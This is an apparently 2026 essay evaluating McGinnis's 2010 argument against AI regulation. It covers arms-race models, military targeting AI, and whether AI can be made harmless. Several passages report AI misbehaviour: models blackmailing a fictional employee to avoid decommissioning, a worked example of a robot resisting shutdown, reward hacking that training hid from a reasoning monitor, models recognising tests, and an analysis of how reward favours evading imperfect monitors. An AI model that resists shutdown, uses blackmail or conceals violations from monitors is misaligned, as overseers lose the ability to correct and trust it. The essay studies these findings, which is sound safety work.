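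McGinnis assumed that power was all, or nearly all, that was at stake. This fits his view that the threats from strong AI were "probably manageable", but Joy believed the opposite. Readers who share Joy's fear have no reason to accept that states would always gain by racing unless McGinnis shows that the danger is small. His case against bans therefore depends on his separate argument that AI can be made harmless.

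His conclusion is defensible even if the danger is real, because a single skeptical state is enough to defeat the agreement. Suppose one state believes in the danger and the other does not. The unworried state thinks only power is at stake, so it races whatever the other does. The worried state can foresee this, and it then scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too.

### Shulman on arms control for AI

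Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, had examined the nuclear comparison in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). He noted that supporters of the singularity hypothesis dismissed regulation because countries compete with each other, and that some of them pointed to failures in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. McGinnis made essentially the same argument in 2010 without citing Shulman's paper, which discussed how the nuclear and AI cases differ.

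Shulman and Armstrong (2011) were more concerned about an intelligence explosion than about drones and other automated weapons. They did not think such weapons would greatly upset the balance between leading powers, because a country that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of even a few months could leave rivals many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm a nuclear power safely.

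Such a large prize gives states a stronger reason to race, but Shulman and Armstrong argued that it also gives them a stronger reason to agree. Deterrence makes one more nuclear power tolerable, whereas merely developing AI of this kind endangers every state, because it could cause an accident or let the winner dominate the others. Each competitor has too little reason to be careful, since an accident would threaten everyone but only one country would get the benefits of coming first. They added that the powers most optimistic about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

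They agreed with McGinnis about verification. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both very intrusively throughout every participating state. They also raised a problem he had missed. Other countries can punish a state that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any punishment.

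They thought that an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk, because AI brings such large benefits. But a more limited agreement could still be very valuable if it prevented a race, allowed slower and safer development, and shared the gains among all the powers. McGinnis argued that a complete ban would fail but never discussed a limited agreement of this kind, so his argument does not settle whether one would also fail.

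Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that early AI systems might help with enforcement if they gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those powers could then impose safety rules and take the next steps slowly. McGinnis similarly hoped that friendly AI would help prevent dangers from other kinds of AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites Shulman's paper for the point that private developers are less likely to stay hidden as government surveillance improves, which could also help with enforcement.

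Better information can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams that compete to build the first AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Disaster became more likely when there were more teams, when they were more hostile to each other, and when they had more information. Inspections may calm a race if they confirm that a rival has stopped, but if they reveal how far ahead the rival is, the state that is behind may take more risks.

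### From bans to "heavy" regulation

McGinnis rejected "prohibiting or heavily regulating" AI on his first page and warned against "complex regulations" in his closing lines, but the reasons he gave in Part III concern bans and treaties. He did not say which rules would count as heavy regulation.

Many rules do not stop research. A government can require companies to test a system before selling it, report accidents, or pay for the damage their products cause. It can do this without a treaty and without finding every researcher working in a garage, because a company with millions of customers cannot hide. McGinnis expected people to evade a domestic ban because AI is profitable. His point is weaker against rules on products, since regulators can usually see where such profits come from.

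His military argument could apply to these rules if they delayed the United States by more than its lead over its rivals. A six-month delay could let a rival that is three months behind take the lead, but not one that is three years behind. McGinnis did not estimate the delay or the lead, and he did not consider exempting military research from civilian rules.

McGinnis made a better argument against regulation in his discussion of grants, where he wrote that government did not know enough to set clear requirements for a friendly AI project or to define what the finished system should look like. In a footnote, he suggested that peer review should replace "bureaucratic mandates" more generally where technical questions are too hard to capture in rules. This was a serious objection to detailed safety standards in 2010, when nobody knew how strong AI would work. It matters less for rules that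 require little technical knowledge, such as making a developer pay for harm.

McGinnis also feared that regulation would delay the help AI could give governments in judging other technologies. That delay would be a real drawback, but it should be weighed against any harm the rules prevent. He presented research grants as an alternative to regulation, but a government can have both. His model was the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, and the resulting drugs still need approval from another agency, the Food and Drug Administration, before they can be sold. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, later counted regulation among the most promising proposals for the medium term.

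### The battlefield argument

McGinnis argued that banning military AI would be futile, and also that such weapons would do some good. If robots replaced soldiers, chemical and biological weapons would become less useful, because robots are less vulnerable to them. An army with no soldiers of its own at risk would be more likely to use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons, and the law of war might allow it less force, since it would have fewer lives to protect. In the long run, robots might also be better than other weapons at distinguishing civilians from fighters.

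McGinnis also expected robotic weapons to favor advanced countries, above all the United States, which was using Predator drones against terrorists without fighting large wars to hold territory. He saw this as a benefit for anyone who believes the United States is, on the whole, the best enforcer of peaceful conduct. He did not consider that a government with fewer soldiers at risk might be more willing to start a war.

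Some of the most important military AI in 2026 assists soldiers instead of replacing them. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from drones, satellites and other sources to help officers choose targets. It helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of McGinnis's reasons for expecting less lethal force do not apply to such a system, because it mainly speeds up the choice of targets.

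His claim about distinguishing civilians does apply, but the early evidence gives it little support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm laborer on his way home from an olive press, lost his right arm, and the two friends with him were killed. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. By this account, the software was better than people at noticing the vehicle, but that did not help anyone tell who was inside.

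Shabibi's investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars and *The Intercept* also compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

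The comparison cannot show that AI caused the increase, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. The figures provide no evidence that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, and they don't settle whether it made them more dangerous.

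The worst known case is the US strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and says media reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In *Minab School Strike*, Shrivastav summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that also blamed rushed targeting and drastic cuts to the teams responsible for protecting civilians.

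How much AI contributed is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found that AI-assisted targeting had contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

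McGinnis said only that robots "may" discriminate better in the long run. That could still prove true, but whether AI protects civilians depends largely on what armies ask it to do. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. He also warned that AI that only copies current military tasks can speed up the errors people already make.

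The war also complicates McGinnis's expectation that AI would favor the United States and that the world would benefit. US and Israeli forces had an advantage in finding targets and had struck 13,000 by the end of the first month, but this did not bring victory, and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region almost nine months after the war began. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in another strike. If the experts are right, a lead in military AI does not ensure the careful conduct that McGinnis expected from the United States.

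McGinnis was more accurate about treaties. He called even a treaty limited to AI weapons a "nonstarter", and on 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to authorize negotiations on a binding one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they told a group of experts to draft rules in 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether the rules would be binding. The parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the powers that opposed authorizing treaty negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

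McGinnis had expected rogue states and the difficulty of verification to defeat a treaty on autonomous weapons. The immediate obstacle in Geneva was that major military powers did not want one, which fits his claim that states will not give up a military advantage. Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and McGinnis had similarly thought that it could be adapted to robots. Most of the governments taking part replied that the existing law was not designed for automated decisions about targets.

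New rules might not have covered the Minab strike. The UN defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision, Maven was not operating as an autonomous weapon under that definition.

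## The premise that AI can be made harmless

In Part IV.A of the essay, which is about a page and a half long, McGinnis defended his claim that AI can be made harmless. He opened by saying that the existential threat "can be dissolved" if there is a substantial possibility of building friendly AI.

That does not follow, because if developers have a 70% chance of making strong AI friendly, the remaining 30% chance of failure could still justify slowing down. McGinnis conceded later in the essay that his approach was "not a guaranteed route to success", and in a footnote that AI was "potentially friendly but not necessarily so". A decent chance of success is enough to justify funding research, but it does not show that states can safely race each other, a claim his argument against bans depends on.

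### Human motives in machines

McGinnis thought people feared strong AI mainly because they imagined machines as human. Humans, like other animals, tend to put their own welfare and that of their relatives first, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. A computer program has no such ancestors, so he saw no reason to assume that it would share the "all-too-human" urge to escape control and seize power.

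This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition. Nick Bostrom later defended a more general version, the orthogonality thesis, in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom meant it as a warning, though, because it also implies that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine kind.

McGinnis allowed two exceptions. Developers might create AI by making versions compete and keeping the winners, "a kind of tournament of creation". A will to power might also emerge from some line of research without anyone intending it. He did not say how likely either was.

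Modern training resembles the tournament in that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced a model's successful attempts at a task. Because it selects for reward rather than survival, it need not produce a fear of death, but a trait nobody asked for can still spread if it helps a model earn reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, partly to help developers find those that favor misaligned traits.

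A machine can also acquire human motives in a way that McGinnis did not consider. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and evolution did shape people. Anthropic's persona selection model is a theory of why this training tends to create human-like AIs. If the theory is right, comparing such systems with people is less of a mistake than it was in 2010.

### Why indifference can be as dangerous as malice

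McGinnis thought the more likely danger was an AI that did not care about people and solved problems in ways that hurt them. He called this indifference "much more easily cured" than innate malevolence, because programmers could make an AI weigh human values in its decisions.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that an indifferent machine would behave much like a hostile one. He posted *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) more than two years before McGinnis's essay came out and summarized it at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, but McGinnis did not cite him.

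*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of that summary, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to take them. It would win fewer chess games if someone changed its goal to checkers, so it has a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". A goal and the ability to foresee the effects of its actions are enough to give the robot these reasons, without any evolved instinct.

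To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more chess games if it stays on and none if it is shut down. Resisting shutdown works half the time and takes time in which the robot could have won 50 games. Resisting therefore gains it 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450 games on average, compared with none if it gives in. The same reasoning applies if the robot's goal is to make vaccines instead of win chess games.

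Designers could make the robot count resistance as a loss of 500 games, and it would accept shutdown. But if it later came to expect a million more wins, resisting would be worth almost 500,000 games, and the penalty would be too small to deter it. A fixed penalty works only if the designers correctly guess how much the machine will have at stake.

Omohundro did not expect barriers to work for long either, because an intelligent system would treat them as "problems to solve". Bostrom later defended the same general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. As LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarizes it, a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so advanced AIs will tend to pursue them.

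The argument applies only to a system that plans far ahead and pursues its goal as hard as it can. An ordinary chess program evaluates only moves on the board and contains no representation of its off switch. People have goals too, and most people do not try to seize everything that might help achieve them. Omohundro also described these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he ended his talk by recommending that designers include human values, the same remedy McGinnis proposed.

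McGinnis and Omohundro differed on what happens if an AI's values are slightly wrong. McGinnis treats such an AI as a faulty product that its makers can reprogram. On Omohundro's account, a capable enough AI resists reprogramming, because new values would keep it from acting on its current ones. The problem is "easily cured" only if the makers can keep trying, so they would have to get the values right, or at least make the AI willing to accept correction, before it became capable enough to stop them.

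McGinnis could have found a similar warning in the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI*, which he cited when discussing indifference. It describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and kills everyone by converting the whole solar system into computers to work on the proof.

### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky later argued that giving a machine most human values might not be enough. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he imagined an AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

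The difficulty comes from how optimization works. Suppose an AI divides 90 units of resources among three things people care about, and the value of each is the square root of the resources it receives, so each extra unit helps less. The best division is 30 each. If the designers leave the third thing out of the AI's objective, the AI gives 45 to each of the other two and nothing to the third. The AI's score, which counts only those two, rises from 11.0 to 13.4.

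How bad this is for people depends on how their values combine. If they care about the sum of all three, their total falls from 16.4 to 13.4, a loss of 18%. If they care about the product, they lose everything, just as wealth is worthless to someone with no air to breathe. Yudkowsky thought human values were closer to a product. He may be right about some, such as survival and freedom, but a future without humor might still be worth something.

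McGinnis could reply that he asked only for AI that does not harm people, and that such a machine could leave most resources and choices to them. That is an easier goal, but "harm" would still have to include the loss of anything people would hate to lose.

McGinnis was right that indifference is a more likely danger than malevolence, and his critics agreed. He was wrong to suggest that a machine needs something like human willpower before it will evade constraints, because an ordinary goal can give it a reason to. In 2010, no one could test his claim that indifference is easy to fix, because no machine was capable enough.

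### From programming values to training them

McGinnis wrote of AI that "can be programmed to weigh human values", and readers in 2010 would have pictured a programmer writing rules. Developers now train a model's values the same way they train its abilities, by showing it examples and documents and rewarding some of its behavior.

Anthropic has published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in ordinary English the values it wants Claude to have and "plays a crucial role in our training process". According to *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026), the aim is to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. But writing down a value does not put it into the model, and experiments are needed to show whether training does.

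The most detailed experiments so far are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. One model reasoned that its purpose was to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", which is almost exactly the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot.

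Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model had not learned this from its rewards. Almost all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no practice in using tools or acting alone. In an unfamiliar situation, it apparently relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction, about how an AI behaves. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

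They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, a model whose initial training had ended before anyone published the dilemmas. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
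| 30 million tokens in which an AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its ethics | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which the AI advises people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

Showing the model good reasons helped a great deal, whereas the obvious fix, showing it thousands of examples of good behavior in nearly the same situation, barely helped. The advice data resembled the test least but needed the least training to work, and the model trained on it also did best on a separate, broader audit. The data's quality depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

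Another experiment used documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support McGinnis more than Omohundro's argument might suggest. Developers found a serious fault in a capable model and greatly reduced it, and the model did not stop them. But they did so by trying many versions of the data, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some versions worked. They also did not expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating.

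The tests are contrived. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something "visceral" to show policymakers. A rate of 22% in such a scenario is weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave in actual use.

A low rate can be misleading too. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave part of the reason in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it recognized when it was being tested.

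### How far the cure spreads

The best evidence for the "easily cured" claim is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods reduced the faults significantly and still worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

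All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether each attempt had helped. No such benchmark exists for indifference in general, because a model may ignore some human interest that nobody has thought to test. This is the same problem as Yudkowsky's missing value.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a less encouraging account of the company's wider experience. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on examples close to the test also generalized poorly and the advice data was an exception. But it suggests that such exceptions were still hard to produce on demand seven months after that work came out.

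In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Omohundro's argument is a reason to hold both views, since the drives he described matter most in systems capable enough to act on them.

### Checking whether the cure worked

McGinnis wrote that the key would be "to assure such programming", which requires some way to distinguish a model that weighs human values from one that has learned to appear to. One of the most useful checks has been the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, but Google has shown how easily training can make it unreliable.

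In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The shortcuts were reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing what the developers wanted. Omohundro had described an extreme example, a chess robot that increases its own record of wins without playing.

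The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of hacking, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

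In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. It was one small run, and no released model came from it, but it shows that a penalty can make a model look more considerate while its behavior gets slightly worse.

Baum's *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this wherever a monitor is imperfect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model earns 6 points for finishing a task within the rules and 10 for finishing it by breaking a safety rule, but loses 20 if the monitor catches the violation. If the monitor catches a fraction *d* of violations, breaking the rule earns 10 − 20*d* on average, which is more than 6 whenever *d* is below 20%.

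Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 4%. But training also gives the model practice at avoiding the monitor, so *d* may fall too. Reward then favors a model that treats safety rules as obstacles, much as Omohundro predicted, even though nobody gave it a hostile goal. Baum adds that alignment training may not help if the model can distinguish it from training on tasks, because the model can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. The analysis shows what behavior reward can favor but does not measure how often models learn it.

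Written reasoning may become less useful even if developers never penalize it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, so researchers can look for bad intentions the model does not write down.

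## The proposal: government grants for friendly AI research

McGinnis thought the US government should pay for the work of making AI harmless. He explained how in a single paragraph of Part IV, where he admitted that the question was "a subtle one".

### How the program would work

McGinnis modeled his proposed grant program on the National Institutes of Health, where panels of scientists score other scientists' grant applications. His panels would consist of computer scientists and cognitive scientists, who would choose projects designed both to advance AI and to provide "appropriate safeguards" for those advances. The program would start "quite modest and inexpensive", and the government could expand it once it had advanced the goals of friendly AI.

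McGinnis gave no budget and named no agency to run the program. The NIH was his model for how to award grants, not for how much to spend, since its budget was about $31 billion a year in 2010. He did not say whether companies could apply, whether grant holders would have to publish their results, or what would count as a safeguard. The research would be civilian, and military AI development would continue alongside it.

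In 2010, a review panel of senior computer scientists would probably have resembled the 2009 AAAI panel, which was skeptical that machines would escape human control. Such reviewers could have judged whether a project advanced AI, but they would have had little reason to be strict about safeguards against a danger they doubted.

McGinnis's requirement that every project advance AI would also exclude useful work. Read literally, it rules out developing a better test for deception in existing models, because the test would add a safeguard without making any model more capable. Much of today's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is of this kind.

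### Why McGinnis preferred grants to rules and prizes

McGinnis chose grants mainly because the government knew too little to write requirements. A grant panel only has to compare the proposals it receives and fund the most promising.

McGinnis also saw ignorance as a reason not to offer a prize. He took his conditions for a good prize from *Accelerating innovation with prize rewards* (Delbecq and Masters, 2008). The objective should be difficult but feasible, judges should be able to measure success clearly, and an impartial authority should pay out predictably. Friendly AI had no measurable end point, and McGinnis thought the government might be unable to define even an intermediate goal.

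He also cited a working paper by Jonathan Adler, a law professor. In a later version, *Eyes on a Climate Prize* (Adler, 2012), Adler argued that the US government should move a substantial part of its climate research money from grants to prizes. An unclaimed prize costs the government nothing, and competitors do not have to win over a grant committee first. A prize can also attract more investment than it pays out. According to Adler, the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight led teams to invest more than $100 million.

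But Adler thought prizes suited climate policy because people could say what they wanted, such as a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. He conceded that prizes may suit applied research better than basic science, and that they discourage researchers who need expensive equipment before they have anything to show. In 2010 friendly AI was basic research without an agreed goal, so Adler's criteria support McGinnis's choice of grants. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, concluded that prizes work when the goal is clear and the path to it unknown, though they found little empirical evidence of how much prizes affect innovation.

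One of Adler's examples shows the risk of relying on expert panels. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea, and nearly everyone expected the answer to come from astronomy. The watchmaker John Harrison solved the problem with a clock that kept accurate time through storms and temperature changes. The Board of Longitude, which included several astronomers, at first refused to recognize his success. Harrison could keep pressing his claim because the law tied the prize to measured accuracy, whereas an applicant rejected by a grant panel has no such measurement to appeal to.

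Prizes are more realistic in 2026 than they were in 2010. Researchers now have public benchmarks for particular faults, including deception and flattery, so a government could pay for measured reductions in them. Delbecq and Masters proposed dividing prize money in proportion to each contestant's success, which requires a way to measure progress but no fixed target. However, such a prize would reward only what the benchmark measures, and some models already recognize when they are being tested. Grants would still be needed to find faults that nobody has learned to measure.

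### The head start

McGinnis gave two reasons for spending public money on friendly AI, and the first was safety. He wrote in his abstract that government support would make friendly AI more likely to emerge before more dangerous kinds. If the friendly systems then kept their lead in calculating power, people could use them to find ways to prevent harm from other AI.

He did not say what those ways might be. The friendly systems might fix software flaws before a hostile AI could exploit them, which would work only if defenders could keep up with attackers. Or their owners might use them to find and stop dangerous projects, which would amount to enforcing the kind of ban that McGinnis had called futile. A university laboratory with a research grant would have no authority to do this, so a government would eventually have to take control of the systems.

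*Creating Friendly AI* contains a better argument for starting early. Yudkowsky argued that growing computing power reduces the skill needed to build AI but does not make it easier to work out how to make AI friendly. Over time, more developers could build a powerful system without knowing how to make it safe. He concluded that friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first becomes feasible. If he was right, a head start is most valuable early on, before there are many rivals who can build AI but can't make it safe.

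McGinnis later gave a reason for wanting the leading systems to be American. In Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that malevolent AI is more likely to come from less free societies, where researchers face less criticism for developing it.

By 2026 a modest grant program could no longer afford to lead in computing power, but it could still lead in safety methods, which cost far less to study. Those methods would protect people only if the companies with the computing power used them.

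### Help in judging other technologies

The second justification was that AI would improve public decisions. AI can gather and analyze information about every fast-moving field, including AI itself, which would help governments decide how to regulate them. Nanotechnology and biotechnology might also change society quickly, for better or worse, but they offer no such help. McGinnis compared AI to "a fire alarm" for dangers that people would otherwise overlook. He also expected it to calm false fears that might stop useful inventions, and to improve forecasts of earthquakes, weather and asteroids.

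A positive spillover is a benefit to people who did not pay for it, and economists treat it as a reason for subsidy. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a system that predicts the side effects of new nanomaterials. Chemical firms would pay $6 million to use it. Better laws based on its predictions would be worth another $20 million to the public, which would pay the company nothing. The company would lose $4 million, so it would not build the system, even though the total benefit would be $26 million. A grant of slightly more than $4 million would make the system profitable.

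Research can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. If the system in this example carried a risk of accidents with an expected cost of more than $16 million, society would be better off without it. Economists treat such harm as a reason to tax or regulate an activity. McGinnis counted only the benefits, because he had already argued that the dangers were manageable.

He also did not consider that AI speeds up the development of the technologies it is supposed to help governments assess. For example, he expected AI to contribute to discoveries that lengthen human life, which would bring large social changes. Governments will be better able to keep up only if AI speeds up their analysis more than it speeds up invention.

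His main example, global warming, points to another limit. McGinnis suggested that earlier analysis might prevent or reduce catastrophes like it. But he noted in a footnote that a chemist argued in the 1890s that human activity could warm the planet, and that people thought a scientist who repeated the concern in the 1930s was eccentric. (The chemist was Svante Arrhenius, a Swede, though McGinnis calls him Swiss.) Few people acted on these warnings, and few might act on an AI's warning if voters and officials do not trust it.

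This justification applies to friendly AI in particular because a government must be able to trust the AI it uses to assess risks. McGinnis promised the benefits only "insofar as artificial intelligence remains beneficent". Officials have to know that the system is not distorting its answers, so research on honest AI becomes more valuable as they rely on AI more.

The case for subsidizing AI's general abilities has weakened since 2010, because private companies now spend enormous sums on them. Those companies have less reason to pay for safety research whose benefits go mostly to the public and to their competitors.

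### The disagreement with the Singularity Institute

In footnote 60, McGinnis wrote that he and the Singularity Institute both thought relinquishment infeasible, but that the Institute seemed to want "a hands-off approach by the government". He thought public support would give friendly AI "the momentum to triumph over potentially less friendly versions", and that the spillovers also justified support.

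McGinnis's and Yudkowsky's positions were closer than the footnote suggests. In the passage McGinnis cited, Yudkowsky argues against regulation and does not discuss grants. He recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology you prefer and trying to speed it up. Unlike a ban, selective support can start to help before it has a political majority, because each additional supporter adds something. McGinnis's program is a form of selective support that uses public money.

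Yudkowsky's objections to committees are relevant to McGinnis's panels. He argued that a review board could help only if it was more competent than at least one leading project, and that this benefit had to outweigh the disruption of imposing the board's ideas on all the others. He asked why a committee that could not work out how to build AI would work out how to make it friendly. He also thought that official backing for any one theory, including his own, would slow further progress.

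A grant panel can do less of this kind of damage because it cannot stop a project it declines to fund. But if one program supplies most of the money for safety research, researchers will tend to propose whatever its panels like.

Yudkowsky also compared a law requiring friendly AI to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts. A programmer who does not understand modularity will write code that only looks modular. Similarly, a grant applicant who mainly wants to build more capable AI could add a few pages on safeguards to meet McGinnis's second criterion, and the reviewers would have to catch this.

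### A race between two projects

Because McGinnis wanted each project to advance AI as well as make it safer, his grants could help careless developers. Suppose a careless project needs 10 years to build strong AI, and a careful one needs 12 because it also develops safeguards. The table shows how long each would take under different grants.

| Effect of the grants | Careless project | Careful project |
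|---|---|---|
| No grants | 10 years | 12 years |
| Both projects gain 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| Only the careful project gains 3 years | 10 years | 9 years |

If the grants speed up both projects by three years, the careless one still finishes first, and everyone has three fewer years to prepare. The careful project finishes first only if the grants speed it up by over two years more than they speed up the careless one.

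Grants must save the careful project more time than they save its careless rival. That is hard to arrange if grant holders publish their work, because the rival can copy the advances and leave out the safeguards. Suppose the careful project would take 12 years and the careless one 10, and that grants save the careful project *s* years, with a fraction *f* of that gain leaking to its rival. The careful project finishes first if 12 − *s* is less than 10 − *fs*, or *s*(1 − *f*) > 2. If it gains three years, less than a third of the gain can leak. If it gains six, less than two thirds can leak, but strong AI then arrives in about half the time.

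Yudkowsky expected safeguards to take less work than this example assumes. He thought programmers would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of an AI as on making it friendly. If time is proportional to effort, the careful project would need about 11 years, and with a three-year gain it could win even if almost two thirds of that gain leaked. He made one exception. If developers had so much computing power that they could produce AI by directed evolution instead of designing it, he expected friendliness to take up most of their effort. Modern reinforcement learning is closer to that exception than to the hand-built AI he had in mind.

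Funding only the safeguards would largely avoid the problem. If research cut the delay they cause from two years to three months, the careless project could copy them too, and it would matter much less who finished first. This approach is closer to Bostrom's differential technological development than McGinnis's double criterion is. But the distinction between safeguards and capabilities is not always clear. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly for safety, and it also helped make chatbots commercially useful.

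McGinnis's two justifications for the grants are reasons to fund capable AI as well as safeguards, even though funding safeguards alone would be the safest way to spend the money. A program that produced only safeguards would not give friendly systems a lead in calculating power, and it would not directly produce AI that could help governments judge other technologies.

### How panels would recognize progress

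The program's reviewers must be able to recognize a good safety proposal. The most direct evidence of how far experts agree on what makes a proposal good comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. To build it, the researchers first had to find out which proposals human experts preferred.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. Those four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

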